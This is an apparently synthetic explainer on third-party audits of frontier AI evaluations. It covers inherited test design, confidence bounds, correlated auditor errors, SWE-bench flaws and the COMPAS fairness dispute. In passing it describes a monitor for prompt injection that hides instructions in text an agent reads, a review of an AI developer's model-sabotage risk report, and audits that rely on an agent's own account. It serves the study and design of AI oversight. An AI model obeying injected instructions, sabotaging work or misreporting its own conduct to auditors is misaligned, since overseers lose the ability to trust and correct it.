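# Third-party audits of AI evaluations that rely on the developer's own test design

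## What an outside auditor checks, and what it takes over from the developer

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release, partly to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation checks that work. The developer is the company that built the model and made the claim being checked, and the auditor is the outside organisation, whoever pays it.

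NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, gives the usual reason for bringing in outsiders, which is that people who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than strangers would be. Developers still have the best access to their own systems, and in 2024 their internal testing was more mature than anything outsiders could offer.

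*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025. Developers took part voluntarily, mostly under confidential contracts that they negotiated case by case. Outside auditors rarely had more than a few weeks with a model, often only days, and they had a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power. These limits give auditors a strong reason to start from an existing test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published to advise third-party evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, is written on that assumption. It explains how to select and run existing tests but not how to build new ones.

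An inherited choice is a decision the developer made about the test that the auditor keeps unchanged. If the decision was bad, the developer's and auditor's results can be wrong in the same way.

In an invented example, a developer says its new model is below the danger level for cyberattacks because it solved 14 of 100 hacking tasks at the first attempt. The model counts as below that level if it solves fewer than 20% of the tasks. The tasks form 10 families of 10, each made up of variations on one kind of problem. The developer originally had 120 tasks but dropped 20 as faulty. An auditor reruns the test on the same model, which solves 15 tasks.

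### The decisions behind a score

The Network calls the full set of procedures behind a result the "evaluation protocol". It covers which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score its responses. The developer in the example made at least eleven decisions, counting the steps before and after these.

The claim "below the danger level for cyberattacks" is about what people could do with the model outside the laboratory, but the score of 14 out of 100 comes from a particular set of tasks that somebody decided could stand for the danger. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers want it to measure. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, discusses a similar case in a report on how its member firms use outside assessors. Many cyber evaluations are "capture the flag" exercises, in which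 the player hunts for a hidden piece of text on a deliberately vulnerable machine. The report says a reviewer should ask whether such exercises test real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. An auditor who reruns them without asking this accepts the developer's judgment that they test the right skill.

An auditor that reuses the developer's 100 tasks also takes over their difficulty, their coverage of the subject and any leak of their contents into the model's training data. The Network advises evaluators to read test items by hand where they can, and to write down what each test is meant to measure and how well the available evidence shows that it does. Another remedy is to use tasks that the developer has never seen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme of evaluations on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation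 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Most auditors reach the model over the internet and test whatever the developer's servers send back, so unless they can verify the model version, they have to take the developer's word for it. Brundage and colleagues list cases in which a company updated a model in the middle of an assessment, or quietly substituted a compressed or weaker version when its servers were overloaded. Outsiders have limited means of noticing such changes.

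The harness is the set of prompts, tools and memory that the test gives the model, along with the limits on time or attempts. A clumsy harness lowers the score, and developers want a low score on a danger test, so it is awkward for an auditor to borrow the developer's harness. The Network says scoring should stay the same whenever evaluators compare models, but prompts and settings may vary when the aim is to find out how much a model can do, because a prompt that suits the model badly shows little about its abilities. Danger claims are about how much a model can do, so the auditor in the example kept the developer's prompts despite having a good methodological reason to change them.

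The auditor may also take over the developer's choice of which attempts to count. The developer counted only first attempts. Someone attacking a real network could let the model try again, so an auditor who also counts only first attempts has assumed, perhaps without thinking about it, that retries don't matter.

Another AI model often grades the answers. The Network wants evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. An auditor who runs the developer's grading program without this check will repeat the developer's grading errors.

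The auditor also takes over the developer's selection criteria, which are the rules for which tasks, runs or results count. In the example, these rules removed 20 of the 120 tasks. All 20 may really have been broken, but an auditor who receives only the other 100 may never learn that they existed. Unlike the other choices the auditor takes over, this one can be taken over without the auditor knowing that there was a choice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, lists inclusion and exclusion rules among the things a report should explain.

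The developer next reduced the results to a test statistic, the number on which the conclusion rests. It chose the share of the 100 tasks that the model solved at the first attempt, with every task counting equally. The same results would have given a different figure if the developer had counted the task families in which the model solved at least one task, or looked only at the hardest tasks.

It also needed a significance procedure, a rule that turns the statistic and its uncertainty into a finding. People disagree about these rules. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) describes the monitorship of the lending company Upstart, where an outside monitor examined whether another lending model could be equally accurate with less disparate impact, meaning smaller gaps in outcomes between groups. The monitor and the company reached an impasse over how the measurements should account for statistical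 uncertainty. If the monitor had adopted Upstart's rule, this disagreement would not have arisen, and outsiders would not have known that the rule was open to question.

The pass mark of 20% may be the easiest choice for an auditor to take over from the developer, since it is usually part of the question the auditor is asked. But a pass mark of 10% would have reversed the developer's verdict with the same model behaviour. Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation are often implicit, so even an auditor that wants to check them has little to examine.

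In the final report, an auditor can repeat the developer's wording ("below the danger level") along with its numbers, and readers then can't tell which parts the auditor checked. For this reason, NTIA considers it critical to disclose an audit's scope and method, especially while audits differ so much.

### Some statistical terms

A model that solved 14 of 100 tasks today might solve 12 or 17 tomorrow, because language models give varying answers to the same prompt. The count would also vary with a new set of 100 similar tasks. Statisticians therefore distinguish the observed rate, here 14%, from the true rate, the rate the model would achieve over an unlimited number of such tasks.

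The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a statistic. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* tasks is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.14 and *n* = 100, this is about 3.5 percentage points.

A confidence bound uses the standard error to set a limit on the true rate. If the whole test were repeated many times, the method for calculating an upper 95% bound would give a figure at or above the true rate 95% of the time. The simplest version adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, which gives 14 + 1.645 × 3.47 = 19.7%. By this calculation, the developer can narrowly support a claim that the model's true rate is under 20%.

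A null hypothesis is the assumption that the tester tries to reject. For a safety claim, the cautious null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is 20% or more. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as low as the one observed if the true rate were exactly 20%. People often misread it as the probability that the model is dangerous. For 14 or fewer successes in 100 tasks, the binomial formula gives a p-value of 0.08. By convention, the p-value must be below 0.05, a cut-off called alpha, so the developer can't use this test to reject the assumption that its model has reached the pass mark.

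The same 14 successes thus lead to two different conclusions, because the bound of 19.7% uses a bell-curve approximation, which here favors the developer, while the p-value of 0.08 uses exact counting. Both assume that the 100 tasks are independent, which is doubtful when tasks come in families. *Evaluation Cards* proposes that evaluators justify their choice of alpha and explain how they checked for such clustering.

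### Who pays and who designs

An auditor's independence usually means financial independence, which is freedom from payments, shareholdings or hopes of future business that could bias its judgement. An auditor can also have methodological independence, the freedom to choose the test and the analysis. Bogen gives weight to both, considering the auditor's interest in keeping a long-term relationship with the company and whether the company controls which systems the auditor examines, what questions it may ask and which findings are released.

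The nonprofit METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, is largely financially independent of AI companies. It has accepted no funding from them and is supported by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, although it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, including its reviews of developers' own assessments. In one such review, it assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR examined Anthropic's methodology, evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards. METR was free to criticise what it read, but the method and most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

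In penetration testing, a company pays specialists to break into its own computer systems. The company may put some systems off limits, but the testers design the attack. Brundage and colleagues describe testers who go beyond the documented requirements, look for failures that nobody expected and combine small weaknesses. A tester who wants to be hired again has a financial reason to be lenient, but has more control over the method than an unpaid reviewer of somebody else's report.

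An audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics falls between these cases and shows how far good contract terms can go. According to Bogen, academic researchers took the money as a research grant to their university, received it before they delivered any results, and published the contract, the audit protocol and the budget. The company could not edit or suppress the findings, except to protect proprietary information. But the audit worked with preset definitions and metrics. All that care over payment protected the researchers' freedom to report an unfavourable answer and did nothing to widen the question. (Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for conflicts of interest.)

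Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should define the metrics, decide how to draw out the model's abilities and set the criteria for success themselves, and should not have to validate approaches that the company has already selected. That seems right as an aim, but it is harder to follow in practice, and there is a hint of this in their own paper. They recommend the second of their four levels of assurance as the near-term goal for the leading companies, and their sample conclusion for that level is that the auditor reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations. So even they expect auditors to spend some of their time on the developer's tests.

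### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Whether an inherited test is a defect depends on what the audit is for. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment.

Confirmation means checking how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusion. The auditor may rerun the tests, review the method on paper, or trace the whole argument from results to safety claim, all within the developer's framework. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods that the auditor develops or selects, including deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or labour it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company's internal use. Such work isn't mainly a check on the developer's claims, and it can get in the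 way of a later check because a specialist who helped write the test is badly placed to confirm it.

The rerun that produced 15 is confirmation. It also fits the Frontier Model Forum's description of replication, because it used the same prompts, the same scoring and a near-identical version of the model. Firms seldom have outsiders repeat everything, and more often direct them to results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. The Forum's example is a model that falls just below a danger threshold. By that reasoning, the auditor chose a sensible result to recheck, since 14% is less than two standard errors below the 20% threshold.

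The same report says that confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, while models near or over one might also benefit from robustness work. The wording is fairly mild, and the association that published the report represents the companies being assessed and presents it as a description of practice rather than a standard. Still, the report implies that for a model this close to the pass mark, a rerun alone would leave out the more valuable part of what an outsider could contribute.

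Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood, sorts audits differently in notes posted on the forum LessWrong. He separates generating facts, by testing a model or attacking a system, from analysing evidence, which means reasoning from existing facts to a judgement about risk. He thinks the skills are so different that one organisation need not do both, and complains that much of the literature, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflates them. He also expects that in the period of greatest risk third parties should generate only a small part of the relevant facts, with the companies reporting the rest. If he is right, auditors will mostly reason about facts produced by somebody else's tests, and will always inherit the choices made in designing them.

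Buck also separates reviewers, who judge an assessment that someone else has written, from producers, who write their own. METR was a reviewer when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. METR and the UK AI Security Institute are producers when they run dangerous-capability tests, and so are the publishers of scorecards such as the AI Safety Index, although they analyse evidence and run no tests. In Buck's table of real and proposed projects, everyone who only generates facts is a producer, and everyone who is only a reviewer only analyses evidence.

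The auditor in the example fits neither pattern. Its rerun produced a new fact, the count of 15, but it wrote no assessment of its own. That count has meaning only within the developer's argument, which rests on the developer's tasks, exclusions, statistic and pass mark. The developer already had a count of 14, and a reader who hears that an independent auditor has confirmed it will probably feel surer that the model is safe. This raises the question of what the auditor has added.

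## What repeating the developer's test can show

The auditor's count of 15 rules out some explanations of the developer's 14 and has no bearing on others. A test score has four components:

score = truth + design bias + implementation error + chance

The truth is the rate at which the model would succeed at the attacks the claim is about, in the hands of someone capable. Design bias is the distance between the truth and the average score the test would give if everyone carried it out exactly as planned. A clumsy harness produces design bias, and so do tasks that are harder than real attacks. Implementation error comes from departures from the plan, such as a grading script that rejects correct answers because they end in a space. Chance is the rest. (The "true rate" behind the confidence bound of 19.7% is the model's long-run score on tasks like the developer's, so it already contains any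 design bias.)

Auditors can repeat a test in several ways, and each exposes different errors.

| Form of repetition | What the auditor does in the example | Errors it can newly expose |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation with the developer's code | Runs the developer's analysis program again on the stored results | A misreported figure or an altered file |
| Blind reimplementation | Writes a new program from the description of the method and applies it to the same results | Slips in the developer's analysis code |
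| Rerun | Gives the model the same 100 tasks again | Slips in the developer's run, and chance in the model's answers |
| New-sample replication | Draws 100 new tasks under the developer's rules | Chance in the choice of tasks, and tasks that leaked into training data |

None of these forms of repetition can detect design bias, which requires a separate test or a critical reading of the method. The more laborious forms also don't necessarily include the easier ones. For example, an auditor who reruns the tasks but scores them with the developer's program has checked the run but not the program.

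### Recalculating the numbers

Recomputation requires few resources because nobody has to run the model. Its value depends on how much of the original work the checker reuses, and two papers from 2026 discuss this unusually openly in relation to their own work.

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, studied a monitor for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. The monitor adds up faint warning signs over many steps. Corll first had a separate process recalculate every headline figure from the raw scores. Two new programs were then written from a mathematical description alone, without access to the original code or the expected answers. Both matched the published figures to six decimal places. Corll puts less weight on an in-house recalculation whose author had read the original code, since that author could have repeated a bug from it.

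Matching answers show nothing about parts of a calculation that the data never reach. Corll lists four points on which the mathematical description might have been ambiguous, including how to treat tied scores and how to take the median of an even number of values. The data had 125 ties among 360 comparisons, so programs with different rules for ties would have disagreed. But the data happened to contain an odd number of values, so the programs could have had different rules for the even case and still matched. Corll therefore built artificial cases to check the even case. In the running example, the same problem could arise with tasks that time out. If none did, the developer's and auditor's programs could both give 14 while treating timeouts in opposite ways.

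Even a perfect match leaves the raw scores on trust, because Corll's checking process never ran the model that produced them.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether robots use the facts they store in memory. For five of their experiments, they verified that the input files hadn't changed, reran the analysis program on a second machine, and got identical verdicts. For one of the five, a program that shared no code with the original also reproduced the counts. They don't claim a second-machine check for most of their other experiments. For two of these, a separate program agreed with the original, which in their words "rules out an arithmetic slip but not an error both implementations share". AI sessions ran all the recomputations, so "independent implementation" here means a second piece of code, not a second kind of checker.

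One of those two experiments contained an error of the kind they describe. Before collecting data, Luo and colleagues registered a formula for checking that a control condition worked as intended. The formula's denominator counted every time the robot read its memory, including times when there was no history to read, so the result was 22/23 whatever the robot did. Any program that correctly implemented the formula would also have returned 22/23. The team noticed the problem after collecting the data and corrected the denominator.

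### Running the test again

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who follow a developer's written procedure often uncover mistakes in how the developer carried it out. They may also find that the model is sensitive to small changes in wording or to temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. An auditor who copied every prompt and setting exactly would miss this sensitivity.

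Running the test twice also reduces random error. The developer's 14% and the auditor's 15% average 14.5%, and if the two runs are independent, the standard error falls from 3.5 points to 2.5. But if the developer's harness is so poorly built that it lowers the model's score by 10 points, the true score is around 24%, which is over the pass mark. The auditor used the same harness, so the average would still be 10 points too low, even after 200 runs.

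Pooling the runs also makes the wrong answer look more certain. The combined result is 29 successes in 200, which lowers the p-value from 0.08 to about 0.03, below the usual cut-off, and the upper confidence bound from 19.7% to 18.6%. The developer now passes a statistical test it had failed, even though repeating the test provided no new information about the harness.

Even 2.5 points is optimistic, because the original standard error reflects chance both in which tasks ended up in the test and in how the model answered them, and a rerun on the same 100 tasks resamples only the answers. If each source supplied half the variance, averaging two runs would reduce the standard error to 3.0 points. If the model always answered the same way, the second run would duplicate the first and the standard error would stay at 3.5.

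How much outcomes vary between identical runs depends heavily on the set-up. Exact repeats changed none of the 388 outcomes in one of Luo and colleagues' simulated robot experiments and none of the 400 in another. With a different robot controller, replaying identical instructions changed about 27% of outcomes. An auditor should find out how much outcomes vary in the set-up it is testing before treating a matching rerun as new evidence.

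Similar totals can also hide different results. Luo and colleagues point out that if ten trials in a hundred change from success to failure and ten others change from failure to success, the total stays the same although 20% of the outcomes have changed. In the running example, the model may have solved the same 14 tasks in both runs and one more in the second. At the other extreme, it may have solved 14 tasks in the first run and 15 entirely different ones in the second. It would then have solved 29 of the 100 tasks within two attempts, which would make it much more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can try again. The auditor can tell these cases apart only by comparing the two runs task by task, which requires the developer's individual results.

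New-sample replication can show whether a result depended on luck in the choice of tasks, and it can expose a model that did well because it had seen the old tasks in training. Following the same written rules doesn't guarantee equally hard tasks, as researchers found when they rebuilt the ImageNet image-recognition test. The new tasks will also share any flaws in the rules. If the developer's rules produce puzzles that have little to do with real attacks, the auditor's 100 new puzzles will have the same problem.

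The new tasks must also be more than variations on the old ones. Corll warns against running four models on three tasks and reporting twelve results, since the four runs of a task share its structure and difficulty. Statisticians call this mistake pseudo-replication. Corll's main finding rested on three independent tasks, which Corll proposed to compare with six harmless cases. A test that ranks these nine cases can't give a p-value below 1 in 84, and running more models on the same tasks wouldn't change that. The developer's 100 tasks come in 10 families, so an auditor who writes ten more variations for each family may have far fewer than 100 new observations.

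### How far a favourable rerun should persuade

A hypothetical reader starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the model is below the danger level and a 30% chance that the test design is so flawed that it reports "below" for any model. If the design doesn't have this flaw, the test gives the right verdict 95% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but they make it possible to calculate how much each kind of check is worth.

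The chance of a favourable result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965 if the model is below the level, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 if it isn't. Since the reader started with even odds, one favourable result raises the probability that the model is below the level to 0.965/(0.965 + 0.335), or 74%.

Now an auditor reruns the test and also gets "below". If the design is flawed, the second result was certain to match the first, so only the part of the calculation for a working test changes. The two chances become 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95² = 0.932 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05² = 0.302, and the reader's confidence rises to 76%, a gain of less than two percentage points.

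Suppose the auditor had instead used a different test with the same 30% chance of being useless, but with flaws unrelated to those of the developer's test. The chances of two favourable results are then 0.965² and 0.335², which gives 89%.

Further favourable reruns soon lower the reader's confidence. A working test that is right 95% of the time should occasionally give the wrong verdict, so an unbroken series of favourable results starts to suggest that the test can't give any other. After ten in a row, the reader's confidence has fallen to 71%. An unfavourable rerun is much more informative than a favourable one. A single unfavourable result proves that the design can produce one, which rules out the flaw the reader was worried about. With one favourable and one unfavourable result from a working test, the reader's confidence returns to 50%.

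Reruns are more useful to readers who already trust the design. If a reader put the chance that the design is useless at 5%, one favourable result would bring their confidence in the claim being tested to 91%. A favourable rerun would then raise it to 95%, while a favourable result from a test with unrelated flaws would instead raise it to 99%.

### Counting auditors whose errors overlap

A design that either works or is useless is a crude picture of shared error. Correlation gives a more general one. Suppose *n* auditors estimate the same quantity, the error of each has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is *n*σ² for the auditors individually plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

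(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If the auditors were independent, *m* of them would have an average with variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of auditors:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ is 0, *n* auditors count as *n*, and when ρ is 1, they all count as one. As *n* grows, the effective number of auditors approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand auditors count as slightly fewer than two.

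In the running example, suppose designs like the developer's typically give scores that are 10 points too high or too low. The design then contributes 10² = 100 to the variance of each score, and chance contributes about 3.5² = 12. The developer and auditor share the design's contribution, so the correlation between their scores, ρ, is 100/112, or 0.89. Together they provide as much information as 1.06 independent testers.

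Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this survey-sampling formula to audits of AI agents, where the auditor may itself be an AI. They cite Guneet Kohli's finding that nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, were worth roughly two independent votes. With nine judges and two votes, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.44. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, both will miss the same 1% of faults if their errors are independent, but 4.9% at that correlation. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the judges were scoring texts, so the correlation may differ in an audit.

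One proposal is to grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence undetected.

| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The system or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same organisation | An outside firm that the audited company pays | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays |
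| Substrate (the underlying technology) | Same model, prompts and tools | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared learned component, and a separate route to the data |
| Evidence | The agent's own account | Logs that the provider controls | Signed records that an outsider has witnessed | Records from hardware that certifies which code ran |

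The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on the three axes. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an average would give too much credit, because somebody who wants an undeserved good opinion needs to defeat only one axis. A regulator's own auditor gets a 0 if they use the audited company's model and rely on the agent's account of itself.

Most of the paper's numbers depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose. In one scenario, a company's internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. Of the faults that the first agent missed, this audit finds and reports 5.9% in two of the four categories and none in the other two. For the 5.9%, they assume that 90% of an agent's misses are common to both agents and that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Varying the first value from 80% to 95% and the second from 40% to 80% gives results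 from 2.0% to 15.7%. The result for the other two categories is zero whatever these values are, because they assume that those faults leave no trace in logs that the provider can rewrite.

The model also suggests that shared technology can matter more than who pays. An outside firm that uses the audited company's model family catches 8.9% of faults in its worst category, while an internal team with different technology and certified records catches 51.6%. These figures also depend on the chosen values, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against reading them as detection rates for real systems.

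Ghanem and Al-Bander's paper gives a small example of how recomputation can confirm the arithmetic without testing the model behind it. In their model, some faults escape every auditor who shares the audited system's technology. At the correlation they took from the nine judges, 4.6% of faults would escape no matter how many such auditors looked. Taiko Toeda replicated the calculations from their published code and pointed out that the correlation between pairs of reviewers can't establish this minimum. A different model that fits the same pairs has no minimum and lets only 0.9% of faults past nine auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander now describe 4.6% as an upper limit.

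None of the three axes covers who designed the test. An auditor could score 3 on all of them by running the developer's 100 tasks with the developer's harness, and still get a result that is 10 points off. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the grade doesn't cover whether an audit addresses the right question, and that a badly designed audit with a high grade yields only "well-attested irrelevance". But they ask that important records state what they cover and exclude, with reasons. In the example, the auditor would at least have learned about the 20 dropped tasks that way.

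### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. If the versions' errors are independent, two out of three will seldom fail at the same time. The method was expensive, and interest was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models produce programs cheaply.

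In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind multi-version programming, that separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version ran on a million test cases. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable. Even so, two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level for the particular problem in their experiment, according to their conclusion as quoted by Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. Proponents of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson accused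 them of making inaccurate statements about the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Programs that share no code can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, and that every version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together once in 10,000 inputs, because both failures fall among the hard inputs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in a million. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind such joint failures.

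The 27 programs shared little besides a specification. An auditor who reruns a developer's test also shares its tasks, harness and scoring, so there is even less reason to expect independent errors. An auditor who designs a separate test can still fail where the developer did, for instance if neither knows how to elicit one of the model's abilities. The 89% in the Bayesian example is therefore close to the best that a second test of the same quality could achieve.

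### A shared error in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of AI programming ability. It gives a model the description of a real bug from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the model's change fixes the bug without breaking anything else. OpenAI explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) that it assembled the test in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many faulty problems. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500.

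OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which had already passed the review by three engineers. According to OpenAI, its o3 model hadn't consistently solved these 138 in 64 independent runs, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. At least 59.4% of them had hidden tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI chose the 138 because models struggled with them, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower.

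Anyone who reran SWE-bench Verified with its own hidden tests would have rejected the same correct solutions. Somebody who saw only the scores from 64 runs would have thought there was overwhelming evidence that o3 couldn't fix these bugs. The runs still helped OpenAI choose which problems to look at, but engineers had to read the hidden tests to see what was wrong with them.

The audit also found an error in the opposite direction. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some of the problems, which suggests that the models had been trained on them. Rerunning the test would repeat this error too. New problems would remove it, but their hidden tests might also be flawed.

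OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test meant to be an improvement. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI has since audited it and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. Some of its hidden tests are again too strict. If that account is right, SWE-bench Pro has partly the same weakness as the test it replaced, as Knight and Leveson's result would suggest.

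### The case for copying the design

If an auditor changes the test and gets a different answer, the developer can object that the changes caused the difference. Psychologists have argued about this at length. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

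Daniel Gilbert and colleagues replied in the journal *Science* in 2016 that many of the repeats had departed too far from the originals. In one case, the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the repeat asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. Gilbert and colleagues noted that repeats succeeded about 60% of the time when the original researchers had endorsed the plan beforehand, and about 15% when they hadn't. They attributed many of the failures to poor copies. But researchers may be slower to endorse a repeat when they privately doubt their own finding, which would produce the same pattern.

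Many Labs 5, a project that Charles Ebersole and colleagues published in 2020, tested whether poor copying had caused the failures. They took ten of the repeats whose plans had worried the original researchers, revised the plans, and put them through peer review before collecting any data. Several laboratories per study then ran both the 2015 version and the revised version, with far more participants than before. If poor copying had been the cause, the revised versions should have brought the effects back, but the median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the 2015 plans, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

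For these ten studies, departures from the original design don't explain the failures. Fidelity can still matter in other studies, and an AI evaluation may well be more sensitive to its details than a psychology experiment. An auditor can borrow from Many Labs 5 the practice of running the old and new versions side by side. Suppose the auditor in the running example reruns the developer's test and gets 15, then improves the harness, gives the same model the same 100 tasks, and gets 25. Differences in the tasks or model can't explain the gap, and the rerun has shown that the auditor can reproduce the original result. Some of the gap could still be due to chance in the model's answers, which a few more runs of each version would settle. For this comparison, the rerun should be as faithful as the auditor can make it, because the effect of any accidental change would be hard to separate from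 the effect of the new harness.

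## When the auditor inherits the test statistic

An auditor who copies the developer's test also copies its test statistic, the number used to reach the verdict. In the running example, this is the share of the 100 hacking tasks that the model solves at the first attempt, which was 14% for the developer and 15% for the auditor. Suppose the model solves 28 of the tasks about half the time and never solves the other 72. On average, it will solve 14 at the first attempt. With five attempts at each task, it will solve about 27 (28 × 31/32), because the chance that it fails a given one of those 28 tasks five times in a row is only 1 in 32. The danger level is 20%, so the model is below it if the test counts only first attempts and above it if the test counts any success in five.

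Recomputing or rerunning the developer's test wouldn't reveal this. Both would keep the developer's choice of what to count, which determined the verdict, and would again give figures near 14%.

### First attempts and repeated attempts

Models with very different abilities can have the same first-attempt score. The table gives average results for three of them.

| What the model can do | First attempt | At least once in two attempts | At least once in five attempts | Five times out of five |
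|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 14 tasks every time and the rest never | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Solves 28 tasks half the time and the rest never | 14% | 21% | 27% | Under 1% |
| Solves any of the 100 tasks 14% of the time | 14% | 26% | 53% | Under 1% |

Which column to use depends on who would use the model and for what. A company that wants a dependable assistant cares about success every time. An attacker working against a live network may get only one attempt before somebody notices, in which case the first-attempt score is a reasonable guide. But an attacker who has a copy of the target's software can practise on it in private, and needs only one of many attempts to succeed.

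The developer could object that it chose the 20% mark for first attempts, and that a test with five attempts should have a higher one. The objection is fair if the developer had some reason to think that real danger begins at 20% on the first attempt. If it picked 20% as a round number, the mark has no special connection to first attempts.

### The COMPAS dispute

Some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) at the news organisation ProPublica compared one such program's predictions for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years.

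ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its main evidence was the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the program had rated high-risk. This was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders rated low-risk, was lower for Black defendants, at 28% compared with 48% for white defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, preferred the positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend. By this measure, COMPAS treated the two groups about equally. Northpointe's successor, equivant, complains in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different base rates, the proportion of each group that reoffends.

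Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were compatible, and that the second in fact implied something like the first. If *p* is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then in any group

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. A fraction *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group reoffend and have a high-risk rating. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with a high-risk rating who don't reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives them as a share of those who don't reoffend.

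Suppose there are two invented groups of 3,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 40%. In both, the program has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating (65%) | 975 | 780 |
| Everyone with a high-risk rating | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| People with a high-risk rating who don't reoffend | 650 | 520 |
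| People who don't reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

An auditor who inherited Northpointe's statistic would find no difference between these groups, while one who inherited ProPublica's would find a large difference, even though both had done the arithmetic correctly on the same data. A redesigned program could satisfy both auditors only by treating the groups unequally in another way. If Group A had Group B's false positive rate of 29% and the same false negative rate, its positive predictive value would rise to 69%, against 60% for Group B, and the program would fail Northpointe's test. To keep the predictive value at 60% as well, the program would have to miss 57% of Group A's reoffenders, against 35% of Group B's, and ProPublica had also counted unequal false negative rates as evidence of bias. When base rates differ, no program can equalise all three figures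 unless it predicts perfectly.

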